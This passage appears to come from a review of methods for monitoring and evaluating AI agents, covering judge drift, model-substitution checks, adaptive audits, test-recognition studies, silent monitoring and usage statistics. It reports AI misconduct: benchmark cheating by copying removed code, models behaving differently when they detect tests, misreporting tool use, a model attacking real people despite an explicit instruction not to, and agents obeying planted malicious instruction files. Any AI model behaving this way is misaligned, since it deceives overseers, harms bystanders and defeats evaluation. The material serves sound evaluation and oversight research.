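A judge is usually a model run by another company, which may update it without notice. If the judge becomes stricter, the agent's scores fall even though the agent's behaviour has not changed. Li's remedy is an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes in the agent cannot affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge has changed.

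Li ran one bet on the new items and another on the anchors. A change in the judge affects both bets and may set off the alarm on the new items first. Li therefore waits for a set number of items, the guard window, before attributing that alarm to the system under evaluation. If the anchor alarm sounds in that time, Li attributes the change to the judge.

The tests used 60 simulated streams for each condition, drawn from two datasets of assistant answers and summaries. Li also tested what the paper calls the industry default, which repeats an ordinary significance test on a rolling window of recent anchor scores whenever a new score arrives. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged answer streams and 67% of the unchanged summary streams, compared with 3% of each for the anchor bet.

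A real update of the judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, made its scores slightly more lenient. With 200 anchors, one of which was rescored for every five new items, the method detected the update in all 60 streams of answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, partly because the alarm is designed to detect falling quality and a more lenient judge cannot set it off.

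Li gave the rule a harder test by telling the judge to score more strictly. With a guard window of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change in scores to the system in 29 of 120 streams of answers. A window of 300 reduced these errors to 10, and to none for summaries. In half of these streams the system had also become worse, and Li counted "judge" as the right answer there too, so a company that gets this verdict still has to check its agent.

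The method can give wrong results if it uses too few anchors. When Li used 50 anchors, rescored one for every 20 new items and simulated a harsher judge, the rule wrongly attributed the change in scores to the system in 48 of 60 streams of answers and 58 of 60 streams of summaries. Human labels can also go out of date if standards change, so someone has to renew them periodically.

Li's datasets contain no agent runs, and rare behaviour would be harder to handle. In the earlier example, a fall in the judge's specificity from 0.99 to 0.98 was enough to ruin the prevalence estimate. With the company's 21 bad sessions and 179 good ones as anchors, the same fall would make the judge wrongly flag about four good anchors instead of two. Detecting so small a difference with the bet would take several hundred rescored anchors. For rare behaviour, anchors are therefore more useful for detecting a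 drastic change in the judge than for protecting a prevalence estimate.

### Has someone replaced the model?

The model that runs the agent may change without notice too. Many companies reach models through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several vendors. A gateway could send some or all requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial services in which about 46% of the endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. The paper introduces its own check, IRIS, which needs only the text a model returns.

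In IRIS, researchers prompt models for short random strings, such as coin flips or digits. Models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases. The researchers first collect strings from a trusted source of the advertised model and from likely substitutes, and train a classifier to tell them apart. They then run a small pilot to determine how many queries the check needs, and fix this number and the alarm threshold before sending anything to the suspect service.

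IRIS can also estimate how many requests go to a substitute. Suppose 5% of strings from the genuine model look atypical, compared with 45% from the substitute. If 17% of the strings from the gateway look atypical, the estimated share of replaced requests is

$$\frac{0.17-0.05}{0.45-0.05}=0.30.$$

This has the same form as the correction for a judge's count. In tests on commercial models that it could tell apart well enough, the method detected a 30% replacement 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases.

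An IRIS alarm does not prove fraud. In a live comparison of providers offering the same model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs, and the researchers attribute these flags to real differences in how the providers compress and run the model. A dishonest gateway may also escape detection, since Zhang and colleagues cite work in which a weaker model learned to pass such checks.

Because the number of queries is fixed, each check can use an ordinary statistical test, but repeating the check raises the chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent and each has a 1.7% false-alarm rate, a company that tests an honest gateway every week has about a 59% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

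### Searching where trouble seems likely

Auditors who find a bad run often look next at similar ones, but they cannot use such a targeted sample to estimate how common bad runs are. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what this kind of search can establish.

In one method, an auditor tests the claim that a system performs acceptably in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. In each round the auditor chooses a subgroup, draws a case from it at random and bets against the claim. The choice may depend on all earlier results, and the auditor may stop at any time. Each bet multiplies the auditor's stake by a factor that depends on the result. If the product of these factors reaches 20, the auditor concludes that the system performs too poorly in at least one subgroup, with at most a 5% risk of a false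 alarm. Early guesses about which subgroup to test are often wrong, so the method also divides the initial stake among many possible starting rounds, which leaves some of it for when the auditor has learned where to look.

Passing a system in such an audit takes more planning, because the auditor must decide beforehand how many cases to examine. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before that point. A pass also means little if the search was poor. In their simulations, audits that used less adaptive search strategies frequently passed systems that had a real weakness.

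They also audited a language-model pipeline that extracts information on housing, substance use and other social circumstances from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The automated auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned from the text of the queries to concentrate on the weak ones. It was more likely to detect the problem than every search strategy fixed in advance, except one that was told which categories were weak.

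### From an odd cluster to a new rule

All these methods need someone to define what counts as bad. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for finding behaviours that nobody has defined yet. The tool compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same tasks, and shows a reviewer which actions are unusually common in one group.

Hodoscope treats each tool call as an action. A language model summarises what the action does and why, leaving out task-specific details. The software then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. At each point, it takes the density of one group's actions and subtracts the average density for the other groups. The reviewer opens the clusters that stand out and decides whether the behaviour is a problem.

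The researchers used it on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that its designers removed from software projects. One cluster stood out for MiniMax-M2.5, which had been copying the original code from the projects' version history. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each, but every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that they lost only two tasks out of 16. The evidence of copying is therefore strongest for MiniMax-M2.5.

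A judge might well have missed this. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it rated reading the history as routine, and it recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing it. Across three benchmarks, a reviewer who follows Hodoscope's suggested order needs to check an average of 1, 3 and 4 actions to reach the first confirmed case, compared with 6, 29 and 91 under random sampling.

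Suppose the purchasing company compares its live runs with its sandbox runs and finds a cluster of edits to existing orders. A reviewer opens a dozen and sees that the agent sometimes gets approval for a small order and then increases the quantity. The auditors define a new category, "raising an approved order above the limit", and the engineers write a trigger for it.

They should then test the trigger on new runs. It is based on the old runs, so it will probably perform better on those than on new ones. The company could finalise the wording at the end of July, apply the trigger to August's runs, and audit random samples of both flagged and unflagged runs.

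A new rule can also make monitoring worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples found with Hodoscope to the instructions of four judge models looking for cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They measured the chance that a judge rates a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one. It rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o mini and from 68% to 71% for GPT-4.1, barely changed for GPT-5.4-nano, and fell from 97% to 93% for GPT-5.4-mini. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, adding the examples reduced the share of cheating runs that GPT-5.4-mini caught from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks. The examples came from the same benchmark as the test, so even the gains may not carry over to other tasks.

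Hodoscope also needs a suitable comparison, because the cluster would not stand out if the agent raised approved orders equally often in the sandbox and in live use. A behaviour that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster. Random audits therefore remain useful after a company adopts such a tool.

### Comparing results across a revision

Each revision makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. Suppose auditors read 900 flagged runs in July and find 21 bad ones. They then widen the definition of a split order, read another 900 flagged runs in September, and find 36 bad ones. The increase may be due to worse behaviour by the agent, the wider definition, or both.

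The company can separate these explanations by using both definitions for a while. If the auditors label August's runs under each and find 22 bad runs by the old definition and 35 by the new one, the wider definition accounts for 13 of the 35. September's 36 is then almost the same as August's 35, and most of the apparent rise since July comes from the change in definition.

An auditor can give both labels in one reading, but the first may influence the second, so a colleague should label some of the runs independently. When the company changes judges, it can have both score the same runs, but it has to do this while the old judge is still available. When it changes a trigger, it can let the old and new versions both flag runs and combine their inclusion probabilities as before.

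A conversion rate measured over a one-month overlap is not permanent. The ratio of 35 to 22 depends on the orders placed in August, and it may differ between subsidiaries or change when the agent changes. It is also imprecise because there were so few bad runs. The company should decide in advance how long the overlap will last, because someone who can end it at any time may do so when the two designs happen to agree.

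## Controlled experiments: the same agent in different settings

To find out whether a setting makes an agent behave differently, an experimenter has to change the setting and keep everything else the same. Comparing an old monitoring design with a new one doesn't show whether the setting has an effect.

### Changing one feature

Suppose the company wants to know whether its purchasing agent splits more orders when it learns of the 500-euro limit late. In one setting, the agent's instructions include the limit. In the other, the agent finds out only when the payment tool rejects an order. The model, wrapper, tools and mock shop are identical. The experimenter takes 400 separate past orders above the limit and randomly assigns 200 to each setting, so that the awkward orders don't all end up in one setting. The experimenter also runs the two settings in mixed order, so that an unannounced model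 update would affect both.

The agent splits 4 orders (2%) when the instructions state the limit and 14 (7%) when they don't. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{200}+\frac{0.07\times0.93}{200}}\approx0.021 .$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1 to 9 points. It excludes zero, so this is fairly good evidence that the setting matters, although the effect could be small or large.

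If the company had tried five settings and compared every pair, it would have made ten comparisons. Even if the agent split orders equally often in all five settings, there would be an almost 30% chance that at least one pair looked different at the 95% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the ten comparisons, so each needs a 99.5% interval. For 4 against 14 bad runs, that interval runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points. It includes zero, so the difference is no longer statistically significant.

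The company could keep the narrower interval if it had chosen this comparison in advance. If it noticed the pair only because the gap was the largest of ten, it should repeat the comparison on new orders.

### Pairs and repeats

Trying each order in both settings can often give a more precise comparison from the same number of runs. Suppose 200 orders go through both, and the agent splits 2 of them in both settings, 2 only in the first and 12 only in the second. The totals are still 4 and 14, but the interval narrows to roughly 1.4 to 8.6 percentage points because some of the variation between orders cancels out.

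Repeated runs of one order serve another purpose, which is to show how much the agent's handling of that order varies by itself.

Repeats are a poor substitute for separate orders, however, because runs of the same order tend to have similar results. If the correlation between them is 0.3, running 20 orders ten times each makes the variance of the estimated rate $1+(10-1)\times0.3=3.7$ times what it would be with 200 separate orders. The 200 runs provide about as much information about orders in general as 54 separate orders would.

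### Ten models in seven wrappers

A crossed design combines every value of one feature with every value of another. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in each of seven wrappers on the same 274 workplace tasks. Every run of a task started from the same files, and a program scored the finished work from 0 to 100.

For nine of the models, the best and worst wrappers differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points on average, and no wrapper was best for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.6 points higher in the OpenClaw wrapper than in Nanobot (95% interval 3.0 to 10.2). These were its best and worst wrappers, so the comparison needs a correction for all 21 possible pairs, which widens the interval to about 1 to 12 points. The result doesn't show which part of the wrapper matters, because all the parts varied together.

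Crossing also shows whether a model does unusually well or badly in a particular wrapper. Let $\bar Q_{mh}$ be the average score of model $m$ in wrapper $h$, and let a dot stand for an average over all models or all wrappers. The interaction is

$$I_{mh}=\bar Q_{mh}-\bar Q_{m\cdot}-\bar Q_{\cdot h}+\bar Q_{\cdot\cdot}.$$

Kimi-K3 averaged 66.0 across the wrappers, the Claude Code wrapper averaged 65.9 across the models, and the overall average was 65.0. If the effects of model and wrapper were additive, Kimi-K3 would have scored about 67 in Claude Code. It scored 60, so the interaction is −7. Testing the wrapper with a different model would not have revealed this.

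The largest gap, 39.2 points, was between Qwen3.8-27B in the OpenCode wrapper and the same model in the Goose wrapper. In 261 inspected runs, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, and 68 of them were attempts to read a file. OpenCode has a file-reading tool, and Qwen made no such mistakes there. Other models in Goose read files through the command line. This mismatch affected only 33 tasks, so it cannot explain the whole gap. Changing Goose only by adding a file-reading tool would show how much of the gap the mismatch explains.

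Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task. Their intervals for average differences account for run-to-run variation, because it adds to the scatter between tasks. But single runs cannot establish which tasks a wrapper affects. DeepSeek-V4-Pro earned full marks on 49 tasks with both the Codex and OpenCode wrappers, on 25 only with Codex, and on 31 only with OpenCode. Running it twice in the same wrapper might have produced different results on as many tasks.

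### What changes when nothing changes

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) measured this ordinary variation by running 77 tasks three times each with three models, always in the Codex wrapper. Their tool, also called AgentSpy, records which programs run, which files they open and which internet hosts they contact. Because it records from outside the agent, it also captures what happens inside a script that the agent starts, which the agent's own log may show only as a single command.

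To compare runs $a$ and $b$, the researchers calculated

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_r \min\bigl(p_a(r),p_b(r)\bigr)}{\sum_r \max\bigl(p_a(r),p_b(r)\bigr)},$$

where $p_a(r)$ is, for example, the share of commands in run $a$ that used program $r$. They did the same for files and hosts and averaged the three results. A value of 1 means the same resources in the same proportions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated runs of one task had an average similarity of only 0.60, compared with 0.30 for sets that included runs of a very different task. An observer who finds a similarity of 0.60 between a sandbox run and a live run therefore has little reason to blame the setting.

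In one task, the agent had to find invented entries in a bibliography. All three runs with GLM-5.3-Flash passed the tests, but the third also searched the web through Bing and DuckDuckGo. The commands in the first two runs had a similarity of 0.67, while those in the third had a similarity of only 0.36 to each of the other two. If only the third run had been live, the difference would have looked like an effect of deployment.

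The three models produced 88 sets in which all three runs of a task passed the tests. Two reviewers flagged 16 of these sets (18%) because at least one run included activity unrelated to the task. This is one-zero scoring again. If only one run in each flagged set included such activity, the share of runs would be 6%.

Bühler and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the effect of context. They gave an agent five tasks with instruction files that told it to run a malicious script, and ran each task five times. They then repeated the runs without that instruction but left any malicious script in place. The agent carried out the harmful action in 18 of 25 runs (72%) with the instruction and in none of the 25 without it. The instruction clearly made the difference, but the 72% is not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in general, because the researchers chose a model known to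 be vulnerable and used only five tasks.

Sometimes a measure cannot distinguish settings at all. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposed describing an agent's actions by their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of steps that are of type $i$. Entropy is zero if the agent always does the same thing and rises as it spreads its steps more evenly over more types. After checking the measure on 72 synthetic runs, Arigbabu applied it to two agents that plan courses of study. One used an OpenAI model in the LangChain framework and the other used Gemini 2.5 Flash in Google's Agent Development Kit. Each did three tasks once.

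Both agents had an action entropy of 2.322 bits. This equals $\log_2 5$, the value for any record in which five different steps occur equally often, and Arigbabu had converted both agents' logs into the same five-step format. As Arigbabu acknowledges, the match doesn't show that the agents behaved identically. The agents also differed in both model and framework, and nobody repeated a run, so a difference in entropy would have been hard to attribute to context or chance.

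### Thirteen identical starts

Chance differences between agents can last if the agents keep notes. Cloos and colleagues left 13 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours, all starting with the same model, instructions, island and blank memory files. Every hour, the software restored the island and cleared each agent's session but kept its memory. Twelve of the agents wrote down a way of jumping onto raised ground. The other never got onto a platform and spent most of its time laying out patterns on the ground.

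The researchers gave every agent the same settings, so the agents first diverged by chance. Each agent's notes then became part of its deployment context and preserved the difference.

Cloos and colleagues tested the role of memory by deleting every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's files. They gave the edited and unedited versions the same four goals, with five one-hour runs for each. One agent had learned to make extra blocks by throwing a rock. Without those notes, it built two towers on average instead of six, while its results on the other goals did not change significantly. Another agent had wrongly noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers removed this belief.

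These are effects of context, because only the memory varied. The statistical evidence is limited, however. With five runs on each side, the smallest p-value the test can produce is about 0.008, while a strict correction for the 12 comparisons (three edited agents on four goals) would require 0.004. Still, the effects appeared where the deleted notes were relevant, which makes them more convincing than differences found by searching through many unrelated measures.

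If a company installs the same purchasing agent in ten subsidiaries, the agents could have ten different sets of notes about suppliers and approvals after a few months. The company should log the notes with the rest of the context and use copies with the same memory when comparing settings.

### Recognising a test

An agent can also behave differently in a sandbox because the setting looks like a test. A sign of being tested could then act as the hidden condition in Srivastava's theorem. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and the AI company OpenAI reported early experimental evidence of this effect. They had trained models not to break rules covertly, and the models then took covert actions much less often in tests. But the models also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness accounted for part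 of the improvement.

In July 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a model can easily tell most tests from real use. They collected runs of GPT-5.2 from safety tests, capability tests and real ChatGPT conversations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each run and decided whether it came from a test. Other monitors searched the original model's reasoning for statements about being tested or thoughts about how someone might check its work.

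| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy classified the run as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning considered the oversight process | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The separate copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The choice of measure matters, as the first two rows show. A reader asked to look for signs of a test could recognise almost every run as one, but the model mentioned being tested much less often while working.

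### Tests built from real use

Williams and colleagues tried to remove these cues by building tests from real conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. On all three measures, the rates in these simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

The method can also predict how often a new model will misbehave. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. In the categories where it could be compared with tests built from deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right in 92% of cases and those tests were right in 54%.

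Its predictions of actual rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Most of their large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, so simulations need realistic tools as well as realistic conversations. Changes in what users asked about mattered less.

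Agents make this problem harder, because a replayed tool call could place a second order or delete a file. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses for coding agents used by OpenAI employees. The simulator could look at the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model, asked to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run, chose wrongly in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of this material, the figure was 11.6%. Both the simulator and the model that compared the runs were based on GPT-5.4, so a different model might notice differences that they missed.

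The purchasing company could replay old orders in the same way, with simulated suppliers and payments. It would still learn little about kinds of orders it had never received, or about failures too rare to appear in its sample.

Realistic tools also don't help if the model can tell from the task that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested the environment separately from the task by running ordinary tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code in a simulated environment. They then showed models one simulated and one real run and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated task offered an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, all the models identified the test more easily.

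The researchers varied the sabotage scenarios by the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the project would change the model itself, and whether a user took part. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help, generally because of the purpose of the research, so the context did affect behaviour.

The measured rate at which a model mentions being tested can also depend on how researchers count. In these tests, another model played the user and could rewind the conversation if the tested model became suspicious. Counting only the final version would miss those suspicions, so Souly and colleagues also counted every version. Across all scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The rates for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% without reasoning and 17.1% with it.

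### Recognising a test and acting on it

None of these rates shows that recognition changed what a model did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether an interaction was a test doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering. The model's reasoning text may not mention this recognition either, and reasoning may become harder to read in future models.

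To measure how recognising a test affects behaviour, an experimenter has to vary the signs of a test and compare what the agent does. For example, the company could run the same orders in two mock shops, one with obviously invented supplier names and one with realistic names. Suppose the agent mentions a test in 60% of runs with the invented names and 10% with the realistic ones, but splits 7% of orders in both. It then noticed the test more often with the invented names, but its behaviour did not visibly change. If it instead splits fewer orders with the invented names, recognising the test is a plausible cause. The experimenter would still have to check whether the names changed the task in some other way, such as by making suppliers easier to compare.

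A model's statements about a situation can be a poor guide to how it will act in it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model continued from, adding evidence that the target was a real, uninvolved person. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

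With about four added pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 pieces. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

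The remaining model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it reasoned more often that someone might be testing its alignment. Mythos 5 often justified attacking on the grounds that its target was simulated. A model's belief that its surroundings are artificial can therefore accompany better or worse behaviour, and an observer should record exactly what the model thinks is artificial. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

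### Watching without telling the agent

An agent may also behave differently because it knows someone is watching (an observer effect). In practice, this is hard to separate from the effect of recognising a test. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), trained versions of a model were more likely to call a situation a test when it included a cue that they were being monitored. If a company tells its agent about the monitor and the agent then splits fewer orders, it may be doing so because it could get caught or because it thinks the order isn't real.

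Silent monitoring is meant to reduce such effects by keeping a monitor's findings out of the agent's inputs. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a monitor that receives tool calls, network activity and other records through a one-way channel. It doesn't question the agent, change the agent's instructions or rewards, or save findings where the agent can read them. It reports only to the people responsible for the test. In the purchasing example, an alert about a split order would go to an auditor's private queue and never appear as a tool message or in a mailbox the agent can search.

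Silent monitoring gives the agent no warning that might lead it to correct a mistake, so it may go on splitting orders all afternoon. In a sealed sandbox, the tester may want to see that. With real money, the company needs a separate control that can stop the agent, and once that control acts, the agent may infer that it is being monitored. Lu would stop a run if it could affect real people or systems outside the test, exceeded agreed limits, or could no longer be monitored properly. More detailed records also take more storage, computing time and review.

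Even if the monitor is silent, the agent may recognise it from other clues, so Lu recommends controls that still work if the agent tries to evade observation. The article proposes a design but doesn't test whether silent monitoring changes behaviour.

Bühler and colleagues compared runs with and without their recording tools, but they measured only run time. Across 12 comparisons with ten runs per condition, they found no significant slowdown. Run times varied so much that the tests could have detected only large effects, and an agent might act differently even if it takes the same time.

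To look for a change in behaviour, the company could silently record every run and tell the agent about the monitoring in a random half of them. This would measure the effect of the notice. To measure the effect of the recording itself, the company would need some runs without it, and for those runs it would need other evidence, such as the suppliers' invoices, of whether the agent had split the orders.

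## Observational studies of agents in real use

Experiments can show that a setting changes what an agent does, but not how often agents encounter that setting in ordinary work. Measuring that requires records of real use, where people choose the tasks and nobody assigns agents to settings at random. Several large studies of such records appeared in 2026. They differ widely even on basic figures, such as the share of agent activity that is programming, partly because they count different things.

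### Who can see what

| Observer | Usually sees | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Each request to the model, with the instructions and history that come with it | Which requests belong to one run, and what happens after the model replies |
| Owner of the agent product | Whole sessions, including interruptions and approvals inside the product | What people later do with the results |
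| Organisation that deploys the agent | Effects in its own systems, such as orders, invoices and changed files | How the same agent behaves elsewhere |
| Outside researcher | Public traces, such as published tools and download counts | Whether any agent uses those tools |

A company can see more of some agents' activity than of others'. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic could see only separate requests from customers' agents, but it could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent.

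Suppose the purchasing agent splits an order for ten seals into two. The model provider receives the requests that led to each purchase, mixed with requests from the company's other agents. The owner of the purchasing software sees one session with two orders. The company sees two invoices, and perhaps an email in which the manager approved both. An auditor needs all of these records to tell whether the agent bypassed the approval rule or had permission.

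The parties all need to store a shared identifier for each run so that they can join their records without mixing up different runs. Anthropic has no reliable way to group the requests it receives into sessions.

Agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, may not keep such identifiers either. Researchers from universities, civil society and industry examined the four most widely used frameworks and found no lasting agent identifiers and no record of which people had approved which tasks. This comes from Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), a machine-written French summary of an MIT Technology Review opinion article. The summary does not name the frameworks or describe the researchers' method, so a company should check its own framework before relying on the finding.

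Even a lasting identifier would not show whether an agent was allowed to act. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) therefore treats identity and permissions as separate kinds of information. *Auditable Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a dashboard showing prompts and tool names can still fail an audit if it omits approvals and who made the request.

In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out that different companies may also hold parts of one agent's record and not share them. They propose a common format for recording the model called, the tools used and the data accessed. The format would include privacy rules from the start, such as who may read a record and how long a company may keep it.

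### A million tool calls

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API, which customers' software uses to send requests to its models. The researchers analysed each call separately, along with the instructions and conversation that came with it. The calls came from thousands of customers, whereas almost all of the Claude Code sessions involved software engineering.

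Claude, the company's own model, scored each API call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and labelled whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone. The researchers gave it no strict criteria for each score, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one.

Among the API calls:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval;
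- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way;
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Human involvement was less common in complex work. Claude found it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

The researchers regard their estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. But they also note that customers may review an agent's work in ways that Anthropic cannot see, which would make the estimates too low. The figures are therefore upper bounds only on the involvement visible in the requests.

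The provider also can't tell whether an action had real consequences. Of the groups of calls Anthropic listed, the one with the highest average risk (6.0) involved hidden code for stealing access keys. The researchers believe many such calls came from security tests. They could not tell whether an agent that ordered a financial trade was connected to a real market.

The researchers found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to approve fewer individual steps and intervene when something goes wrong. A company that counted only approvals would underestimate how closely its experienced staff watch the agent.

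The agent also stopped by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it, though this doesn't show that it asked at the right moments.

### Calls or sessions?

A sample of tool calls gives long sessions more weight than short ones. Suppose customers run 10 coding sessions of 200 calls each and 90 customer-service sessions of 5 calls each. Coding then makes up 10% of the sessions but 82% of the calls (2,000 of 2,450). Altmann noticed the same bias when people observing animals choose among interactions already in progress.

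It can also hide behaviour that happens once per session. If every service session ends with an irreversible email to a customer and the coding sessions contain no irreversible actions, only 3.7% of calls are irreversible, but 90% of sessions contain an irreversible call. So the 0.8% that Anthropic found does not mean 99.2% of agent runs were free of irreversible actions.

Nearly half of the API calls in Anthropic's study were for software engineering. If each coding session had 40 times as many API calls as other sessions, coding would make up only about 2.4% of sessions. The true ratio is unknown, but Anthropic acknowledges that its method overrepresents work that involves many successive calls.

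If the length of each session is known, the correction is simple. Let $n_i$ be the number of calls in the session that sampled call $i$ came from, and let $c_i$ be 1 for a coding session and 0 for any other. The estimated share of coding sessions is

$$\hat s=\frac{\sum_i c_i/n_i}{\sum_i 1/n_i}.$$

In the example, the 2,000 coding calls count for 1/200 each and add up to 10. The 450 service calls count for 1/5 each and add up to 90, so the formula gives 10%, the correct share. Auditors use the same inverse-probability weights. But the formula needs session lengths, which a provider knows only if it can link requests from the same session.

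The right unit depends on the question. A company that wants to know how many actions a safeguard must check should count calls, while one that wants to know how many customers got an unwanted email should count sessions, or perhaps customers. A company comparing two settings should use the same unit in both and report how long the sessions are.

### Why the typical turn barely changed

Anthropic also measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

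Such a change would barely affect the average. If the longest 0.1% of turns each grew by 20 minutes and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by only 1.2 seconds and the median would not change. A small random sample would also miss it, because only about one turn in 1,000 is above the 99.9th percentile. But an agent can do the most without anyone stepping in during its longest turns, so a monitor should track them separately.

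The rise does not show that the agent changed. More capable models may finish the same work faster, while users may be giving them harder work. The researchers argue that capability alone would have produced jumps when new models came out, whereas the increase was smooth. This is reasonable, but the seven-day averages they plotted would smooth out a jump, and it would be smoother still if users switched to new models gradually.

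After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic offers two possible explanations, neither of which requires any change in the agent. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

An influx of new users can distort a trend. Suppose new users let the agent run without approvals in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%. If each group accounts for half of all sessions, the overall rate is 30%. If new users then grow to three quarters of sessions, the overall rate falls to 25%, although neither group has changed its habits. If each group's rate had also risen by five percentage points, the overall rate would have stayed at 30%, hiding the increase.

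An analyst can correct for this by calculating each group's rate and weighting the groups the same way every month. With the original half-and-half mix, the last case gives 35%, which shows the five-point rise. This corrects only for recorded differences. Following the same users over time also helps, but people who reach 750 sessions are unusually committed and may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start.

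Changes in the work have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up study, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. The share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. If the agent misbehaves more often when it fixes code than when it writes reports, its overall rate of misbehaviour would have fallen without any change in the agent.

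In the follow-up study, the agent also did more per prompt for expert users, taking about twelve actions on average, compared with about five for novices. The difference remained when the researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value. However, they did not assign users to the agent at random, and Claude inferred each user's expertise from the session, partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore have made the user look less expert.

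### Misbehaviour in Meta's coding agent

Meta can read far more of the record because it runs a coding agent for thousands of its own developers. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company monitors that agent and tries to correct it while it works.

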